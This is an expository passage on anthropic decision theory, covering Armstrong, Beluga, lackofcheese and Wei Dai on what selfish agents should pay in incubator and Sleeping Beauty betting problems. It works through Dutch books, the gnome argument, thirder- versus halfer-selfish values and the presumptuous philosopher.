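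A bookmaker can exploit the gap between the two prices. While Beauty doesn't know her room, he sells her the heads ticket for £2/3 and promises to cancel the sale if she turns out to be in Room 2. He also offers a side bet that pays her £1/24 in Room 1 and costs her £1/8 in Room 2. Then they both learn which room she is in, and if it is Room 1, he buys the ticket back for £1/2.

| Deal | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 |
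|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket at £2/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Side bet | +1/24 | +1/24 | −1/8 |
| Sells the ticket at £1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Total | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

Each deal looks fair to her when she makes it. For the first two, she gives half the weight to heads and a quarter to each room on tails. Her expected gain is then 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 on the ticket and 1/48 + 1/96 − 1/32 = 0 on the side bet. When she sells, she knows she is in Room 1 and thinks £1/2 is the right price. If the bookmaker added a penny to each deal, she would be keen to accept them all and would still lose more than nine pence.

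He needs the cancellation and the side bet because selfish copies don't pool their losses. *Simple Dutch books versus Sleeping Beauty halfers* describes a simpler Dutch book against "double halfers", who give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after they learn that it is Monday. At every waking, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. When she learns that it is Monday, she accepts another that loses $11 on heads and wins $15 on tails. She loses $1 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

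A selfish Beauty who drops her commitments uses the same odds as a double halfer, but these particular bets wouldn't guarantee her a loss. On tails, the woman in Room 1 would finish $7 ahead and the woman in Room 2 would finish $8 behind, and neither cares about their combined loss. In the table above, by contrast, everyone who exists loses £1/8.

If she keeps her commitment instead, she pays up to £2/3 for the heads ticket in Room 1. This matches SSA, under which the probability of heads rises to 2/3 on Monday. Conitzer notes that Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book against halfers of this sort in 2008, using one bet on Sunday at odds of 1/2 and another on Monday at odds of 2/3. But the incubator variant has no Sunday, so nobody can make the earlier bet.

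Armstrong accepted that a selfish Beauty who breaks her precommitments may be open to a money pump, and said one could argue that she should therefore keep them. Armstrong's paper also prompted Dai to write a separate post about selfishness in general, *Where do selfish values come from?* Suppose an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that the copy will choose the two units. But if the copy is still an egoist, it will take the one. An egoist who foresees this therefore has a reason to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

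One of Dai's models of selfishness resembles Armstrong's Room 1 case: an agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who didn't make the same observation. Such an agent could freeze its current values, or it could decide that letting observations change its values was a mistake and return to the values it had before. If it returns to the values it had before its first observation, it is no longer selfish. Dai left the choice open and wondered whether selfishness raises as many philosophical difficulties as altruism.

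### When does news change the odds?

Dai's example of 100 people, 99 of whom hear the true result of a coin toss, raises the same problem without copying anyone. Dai treated the word "heads" as Armstrong had treated "Room 1", and so reached a price of $0.50 instead of the sensible $0.99. On this treatment, hearing "heads" narrows the set of people the listener might be but leaves the odds on the coin even.

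The same problem arises in Manfred's game. A selfish decider who kept even odds after being picked would value yea at $550 and nay at $700, so she would abandon her plan to say yea.

Dai concluded from this that a selfish agent of Armstrong's kind never changes her betting odds unless the evidence rules out a whole world. If the universe is infinite, so that everything possible happens somewhere, every possible report reaches someone in every world, and she never changes her odds.

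Armstrong replies that she must allow for how likely she was to hear "heads" in each case. This is surely right about the 100 people, but it seems to apply to Room 1 as well. A Beauty is certain to be in Room 1 if the coin lands heads, and has an even chance of being there if it lands tails. If she adjusts her odds for this, she breaks even where 1 − x = x/2, which again gives £2/3. She would then have no wish to break her commitment, so the bookmaker could not exploit her.

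Armstrong could say that the cases differ because the 100 people exist however the coin lands, whereas the woman in Room 2 exists only on tails. He set out to avoid asking how likely it is that "I" am one copy rather than another. But then selfish agents need a rule to determine which news should change their odds and which should change their values, and the isomorphic decisions axiom doesn't provide one.

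The two agreed to continue in a private chat, and the public thread ends without a resolution. Dai remained fairly confident that Armstrong's account of selfish preferences was wrong, and preferred UDASSA, an approach that gives more weight to observers whom a short computer program can pick out. Dai thought its answers were closer to SIA's, but didn't know how to make it handle copying or death.

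### Adam and Eve

Armstrong examined selfish precommitment more directly in *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, using a thought experiment Bostrom designed to challenge SSA. Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and if they conceive they will have trillions of trillions of descendants. If they reason as in the Doomsday argument, they should be almost certain that they won't conceive. So they firmly resolve to have sex unless an edible animal wanders into their cave in the next few minutes, and then they expect one to appear.

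Armstrong replaces the animal with two coupons. C1 pays Adam and Eve £1 if they have no descendants, and C2 pays them £1 if they have 10²⁴. They will have sex exactly once, with a 50% chance of pregnancy, and everyone is selfish. He then asks whether there was ever a time when they didn't know who they were. Perhaps all humans are born fully rational and know which worlds are possible, but don't yet know their own place in them.

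A baby in this position reasons that if there are no descendants, she must be Adam or Eve, so C1 is worth £1 to her. If there are descendants, her chance of being Adam or Eve is only 2/(2 + 10²⁴), and C2 is worth that many pounds. The two worlds are equally likely, so she values C1 about 5 × 10²³ times as highly as C2. What Adam and Eve do once they know who they are depends on the scenario:

| Scenario | How Adam and Eve value the coupons |
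|---|---|
| They always knew who they were | Equally |
| They began in ignorance and could not precommit | Equally, once they know |
| They began in ignorance and could precommit | C1 about 5 × 10²³ times as highly |
| They always knew, but act as if they had precommitted in ignorance | C1 about 5 × 10²³ times as highly |

So there is no paradox if they always knew who they were, or if they can change their minds when they find out. An Adam who made a binding commitment before he knew who he was would trade a hundred billion trillion C2 coupons for a single C1. He still puts the chance of having children at 50%, even though the trade makes him look almost certain that he will have none. He makes it because, when he committed to it, he would almost certainly have been one of the descendants if there were going to be any.

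In the last scenario nobody was ever ignorant, so it is less clear why anyone would behave like this. Armstrong answers that it lets selfish people trade when they can't otherwise agree on a fair division. They accept whatever terms they would have chosen without knowing who they were, which is the "veil of ignorance" that the philosopher John Rawls used to think about justice. A deal among selfish agents is also most plausible in this scenario, because Adam and his descendants have conflicting interests to settle.

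Average utilitarians would value C1 just as highly in all four scenarios, whether or not they know who they are, because a pound raises the average far more in a world of two people than in a world of 10²⁴. Selfish people value it as highly only while they don't know who they are, or if they act as though they still didn't. Armstrong thought that Adam should certainly keep his commitment if he had to decide at once and somebody could profit from his inconsistency. If nobody could, Armstrong did not find it obvious that a choice made before Adam knew who he was should still bind him.

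## Two meanings of "selfish", two prices

In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), a LessWrong user called Beluga accepted Armstrong's prices for total and average utilitarians but rejected his price for selfish people. Beluga argued that a selfish person in the incubator experiment should pay up to £2/3.

Beluga first imagines that the incubator wishes people well and chooses the price they will pay. For utilitarians, it would choose the same prices as Armstrong. But it can't adopt the conflicting goals of selfish people, so they need a different adviser.

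### A gnome in each cell

Beluga puts a gnome in each of the two cells before the coin toss. If a person appears in its cell, the gnome adopts that person's goals and advises her. On tails both cells fill, so each gnome is certain to see someone. On heads only one fills, so each gnome has an even chance. A gnome who sees a person should therefore think tails twice as likely as heads, which makes buying worth

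1/3 · (−x) + 2/3 · (1 − x) = 2/3 − x

to a selfish person. Halfers and thirders disagree about what someone can learn from her own existence, but the gnome exists however the coin lands. It has only learned that its cell is occupied, and Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to ignore its advice.

The same reasoning gives the wrong prices for utilitarians. An average utilitarian also gains 1 − x on tails, so the gnome tells her to pay up to £2/3 instead of £0.50. A total utilitarian counts two gains on tails, so buying is worth 4/3 − 5x/3 and the gnome tells her to pay up to £4/5 instead of £2/3.

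A commenter called lackofcheese traced the mistake to the gnome whose cell stays empty. On heads, the person next door loses x. A total utilitarian cares about that loss wherever it happens, but a gnome who has seen nobody has no goals and ignores it. Suppose instead that each gnome always has the goals its occupant would have had. Before the toss, there is a 1/4 chance of heads with its cell empty, a 1/4 chance of heads with its cell full, and a 1/2 chance of tails. For a total utilitarian, buying is then worth

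1/4 · (−x) + 1/4 · (−x) + 1/2 · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

and the price is £2/3 again. If the gnome ignores the empty-cell case, the first term disappears and the price rises to £4/5.

| The person's values | Gnome ignores worlds where its cell is empty | Gnome cares about them as she would |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | £4/5 | £2/3 |
| Average utilitarian | £2/3 | £1/2 |
| Selfish | £2/3 | £2/3 |

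The repair corrects both utilitarian prices but doesn't change the selfish one, because lackofcheese assumes that a selfish person has nothing at stake in a world where she doesn't exist.

The utilitarians' gnomes still face a puzzle. At £0.75, a gnome who has just seen a total utilitarian expects buying to earn her and any copy of her about eight pence in total. But before the toss, the gnome would expect the same policy to lose 12.5 pence on average. lackofcheese recommends sticking to the earlier evaluation, because someone who ignores how her linked decisions affect worlds she has ruled out gives everyone else permission to do the same, which she wouldn't want.

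### Armstrong's doubts about the gnomes

Armstrong replied that adding observers can change an anthropic problem, even if nobody cares about them. He gave two examples, each of which changes only the gnome who has nobody to advise. In the first, that gnome is removed, leaving one gnome on heads and two on tails. Every gnome then sees a person, and the most they advise a selfish person to pay falls to £0.50. In the second, both gnomes remain, but the one with the empty cell hates the person next door. It welcomes her loss on heads, which cancels the other gnome's regret, so the gnomes recommend buying at any price below £1.

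Beluga answered that gnomes created after the toss are in the same position as the people, so we can't learn anything new from them. To exclude the hostile gnome, Beluga proposed that a selfish person should follow a gnome's advice only if the gnome shares her goals wherever she exists and is indifferent wherever she doesn't.

This condition is reasonable, but it assumes that selfish people are indifferent to worlds without them. A lot depends on this assumption, as another variation from the same discussion shows. If each gnome adopts the goals of the nearest person, both gnomes count the one person's loss on heads, and buying is worth 1/2 − x. lackofcheese objected that a selfish person doesn't care about one of the worlds this gnome cares about, and the underlying disagreement is about whether she does.

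### Jack and Roger

Armstrong came to think that lackofcheese's argument was sound and that it didn't need gnomes. Call the two people on tails Jack and Roger, and suppose that on heads the machine is equally likely to create either of them. If Jack cares only about Jack, buying is worth

1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4

to him, and he pays up to £2/3. Roger reasons in the same way.

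But Armstrong then wondered whether the names "Jack" and "Roger" were misleading, since the people in the experiment are identical. If the one person on heads is exactly like Jack, it isn't obvious why Jack should care whether that person is "really" him. Armstrong asks whether we would treat a friend differently if we learned that he was a perfect copy and the original had never existed. A selfish agent who sees no difference will count the loss on heads as his own, whoever suffers it. Buying is then worth 1/2 − x, and his price is £0.50. Armstrong compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, on which you survive as whoever continues you most closely.

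Beluga had also defended £0.50, as devil's advocate. Beluga suggested that an egoist cares about his future self because the two are connected, but has no such connection to whoever might have been in his cell if the coin had landed differently. Beluga then asked whether ordinary selfishness might allow both prices.

Armstrong's answer was yes. He called the agent who pays £2/3 "thirder-selfish" and the one who pays £0.50 "halfer-selfish". In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* he calls them "physically" and "psychologically" selfish, and compares them using two otherwise identical people named Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. These are Beauty's gains from buying:

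| World | Probability | Thirder-selfish | Halfer-selfish | Average utilitarian | Total utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x | −x | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 2 − 2x |
| Expected gain | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − x | 1 − 3x/2 |
| Break-even price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £1/2 | £2/3 |

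The two selfish Beauties differ only in the utility they assign to the world where Snow White exists alone. The thirder-selfish Beauty assigns it 0 and the halfer-selfish Beauty assigns it −x, which accounts for the whole difference in price.

The halfer-selfish column is the same as the average utilitarian's, so Armstrong's old argument from equivalence still works for the halfer-selfish Beauty. The thirder-selfish Beauty has half the total utilitarian's expected utility, so she will pay the same price. The factor of two matters only for mixed motives. A Beauty who gives equal weight to average and total welfare pays up to £0.60, while one who gives equal weight to average welfare and thirder-selfishness pays up to about £0.57.

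That entry also affects Armstrong's earlier description of a selfish Beauty as an even mixture of a selfless Beauty and an "Anti-Beauty", who counts her copy's gains as losses. If Anti-Beauty is also pleased when Snow White exists in her place and loses money, her expected gain is zero at every price, and the selfish Beauty pays up to £2/3 instead of £0.50.

Other preferences give other prices. If Beauty counts Snow White's loss at a fraction w of her own, she breaks even at 2/(3 + w), or about £0.57 when w is one half. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as a single copy but not as two. Someone who was selfish in this "non-branching" sense would value nothing that happened on tails, so she wouldn't pay anything for the coupon.

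### Is one of them more truly selfish?

Armstrong concluded that the question of what a selfish agent should pay is badly posed. Ordinarily, a selfish person expects to have one slowly changing future self at a time, and cares about that self's happiness. This description is enough to determine what she wants in a world without copying, where it fits both selfish Beauties, but not what she wants when a machine might make two of her, or might make someone exactly like her instead. A halfer-selfish person would happily step into a teleporter that scanned her, built a copy elsewhere and destroyed the original, while a thirder-selfish person might refuse.

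A commenter objected that two ways of extending a concept can fit all the familiar cases without being equally good. Suppose two early humans agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, then argue about whether a penguin is one. Their earlier agreement doesn't settle the argument, but one answer may still be best. The objection seems right, because Armstrong shows only that everyday selfishness doesn't settle the price, and something else still might.

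However, neither extension looks clearly more natural. lackofcheese asked why a selfish Beauty should care about Snow White's loss on heads, when Beauty herself doesn't exist, but ignore Snow White's gain on tails, when they both do. Armstrong replied that these are simply the agent's values, and that people do have values like this. If one of their duplicates joined a silly religion and the other lived in a way they approved of, many people would regard the second as their true self and put all their efforts into helping that one. This example shows that people might favour the duplicate they prefer, but it doesn't explain why someone would stop caring about an identical double once she herself existed too.

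A different problem for the thirder-selfish Beauty is that she must care whether the lone person on heads is Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, although nobody in either world could tell the difference. She also needs a probability for each possibility. The table's two probabilities of 1/4 are based on the assumption that the machine is equally likely to create either person.

### Learning a name or a room

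lackofcheese also described a selfish agent whose price changes for no good reason. In any world, he cares about the average happiness of everyone who might be him, given what he knows. Before he learns his name, he averages over Jack and Roger on tails and counts the lone person on heads in full, so he pays up to £0.50. If he learns that he is Jack, the heads world in which only Roger exists drops out. Tails now has twice the weight of heads, and he pays up to £2/3. The same thing happens if he learns that he is Roger. So he refuses a coupon at £0.55 while knowing that either name would make him want it.

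Armstrong's main answer was that this agent has no utility function over worlds, because such a function has to give each world one value and the agent's valuation changes when he learns his name. Before he learns it, he counts the loss on heads in full whether Jack or Roger exists. Once he knows he is Jack, he counts it only if Jack exists. If Jack gives Roger's loss no weight, he is thirder-selfish and pays £2/3 throughout. If he gives it full weight, he is halfer-selfish and pays £0.50 at first.

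That doesn't fully remove the problem, because a halfer-selfish Jack keeps his price of £0.50 only if his decision stays linked with Roger's after they learn their names. If learning their names lets them choose separately, Jack can buy without causing Roger to buy. Buying then costs Jack x in one heads world and gains him 1 − x on tails, so he will pay up to £2/3. Armstrong appealed to linked decisions, but this did not satisfy lackofcheese. Giving something up can make sense if it means you would have gained more had things gone differently, but the agent who refuses at £0.55 is worse off whether he turns out to be Jack or Roger.

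A thirder-selfish Beauty also avoids the trouble that Wei Dai found with the ticket that pays £1 on heads. Suppose she considers buying it if she turns out to be in Room 1, and that on tails she is equally likely to be in either room. She gains 1 − x if she exists alone on heads, loses x if she is in Room 1 on tails, and gets nothing in the other two cases. Each case has a probability of 1/4, so the commitment is worth

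1/4 · (1 − x) + 1/4 · (−x) = (1 − 2x)/4,

and she would commit to any price up to £0.50. When she learns that she is in Room 1, the two cases that remain are still equally likely, so her price is still £0.50. The bookmaker who exploited Armstrong's original selfish Beauty relied on a gap between these two prices, and here there is no gap.

This counts in favour of thirder-selfish values, but it is only one bet. A thirder-selfish person who is about to be copied could still want her copies to share with each other while knowing that they won't. Consistent betting also doesn't show that selfish people have these values.

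### The presumptuous philosopher again

Armstrong's treatment of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher depends on the same distinction. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, he assumes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. If each universe contained exactly one philosopher, SIA would favor neither. The larger universe would have more observers, but each would be less likely to be the philosopher, and the two effects would cancel.

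Suppose the philosopher is offered a bet that wins £1 if the universe is the larger one and loses £L if it is the smaller one. A halfer-selfish philosopher counts whoever exists in the smaller universe as himself. The bet is worth 1/2 − L/2 to him, so he risks at most £1.

A thirder-selfish philosopher cares only about one individual, who certainly exists in the larger universe. If the lone philosopher in the smaller universe is equally likely to be any of the N = 10²⁴ candidates, that individual has a 1/N chance of existing there. The bet is therefore worth 1/2 − L/(2N) to the thirder-selfish philosopher, so he will risk up to a trillion trillion pounds to win one pound.

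In his 2017 text, Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, but by his own definitions only a halfer-selfish one does. He is more careful in discussing the Doomsday argument, where he attributes halfer-like behaviour to "psychologically selfish" agents and average utilitarians. Beluga saw that a selfish price of £2/3 leads to extreme bets on a large universe, but accepted those bets and said they weren't a very strong objection.

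Unlike a total utilitarian, the thirder-selfish philosopher can't justify these bets by pointing to the other philosophers' winnings. He accepts the odds because, if the smaller universe is the real one, somebody else will almost certainly be the one who pays. This makes sense given his values, but Bostrom found the same behaviour absurd in a believer in SIA.

### Where selfish values come from

The thirder-selfish Beauty cares about one particular individual, but in the incubator she doesn't know which individual she is. Dai raises a similar difficulty about ordinary humans in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asking how a baby comes to care about itself more than others when it isn't born with a detailed description of itself in its brain.

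Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first values certain perceptions, such as its own pleasure. The second cares about an individual who fits a fixed description given by its designer. The third, which resembles the Room 1 case, narrows its concern as it makes observations. Only the second would be content to keep its values and its way of deciding. In a "counterfactual mugging", someone tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they reward you only if you are the sort of person who would pay on tails. Before the toss, the first and third agents would each prefer to be an agent who pays, but they would refuse once the coin landed tails.

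One commenter answered that the brain doesn't need a description of the person it belongs to, because it can just point to that person. Similarly, the same position on two computers' disks can hold different data. This would explain how identical copies can have different selfish goals. But the pointing has to happen inside a particular person, so it doesn't determine what that person should want in a world where only her double exists.

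Armstrong's explanation is evolutionary. Genes spread better if the person carrying them looks after her own future, because her present choices affect her future self more than they affect anyone else, even an identical twin. Our ancestors never met their duplicates, so evolution did not favour one way of extending selfishness to duplicates over the other.

Armstrong also thinks that most selfish values are unstable. Like Dai's egoist, a causal decision theorist who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to change her values before she is copied, for example to valuing all her copies equally. He allows some exceptions, such as someone who sees herself as a different person at every moment and doesn't value her future selves. She will probably die soon, but that isn't a problem by her own standards.

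In 2024 Dai returned to the subject in a discussion of Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Dai argued that if agents who can change themselves have reason to give up selfish values, most agents may eventually descend from ones who did, and it would be strange if the right values for us were ones that hardly anyone kept. Dai was as undecided as in 2011 about what to do with selfish values.

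DiGiovanni replied that those agents would behave differently because their predecessors had bound them, and that nobody had bound him. An earlier self who didn't yet know who he would be might have wanted him to choose differently, but he had never been in that position. A person the incubator has just created could say the same, because she has no earlier self whose plans she could be breaking. Beauty, by contrast, knows on Sunday that the experiment is coming and has a reason to change what her later selves will want.
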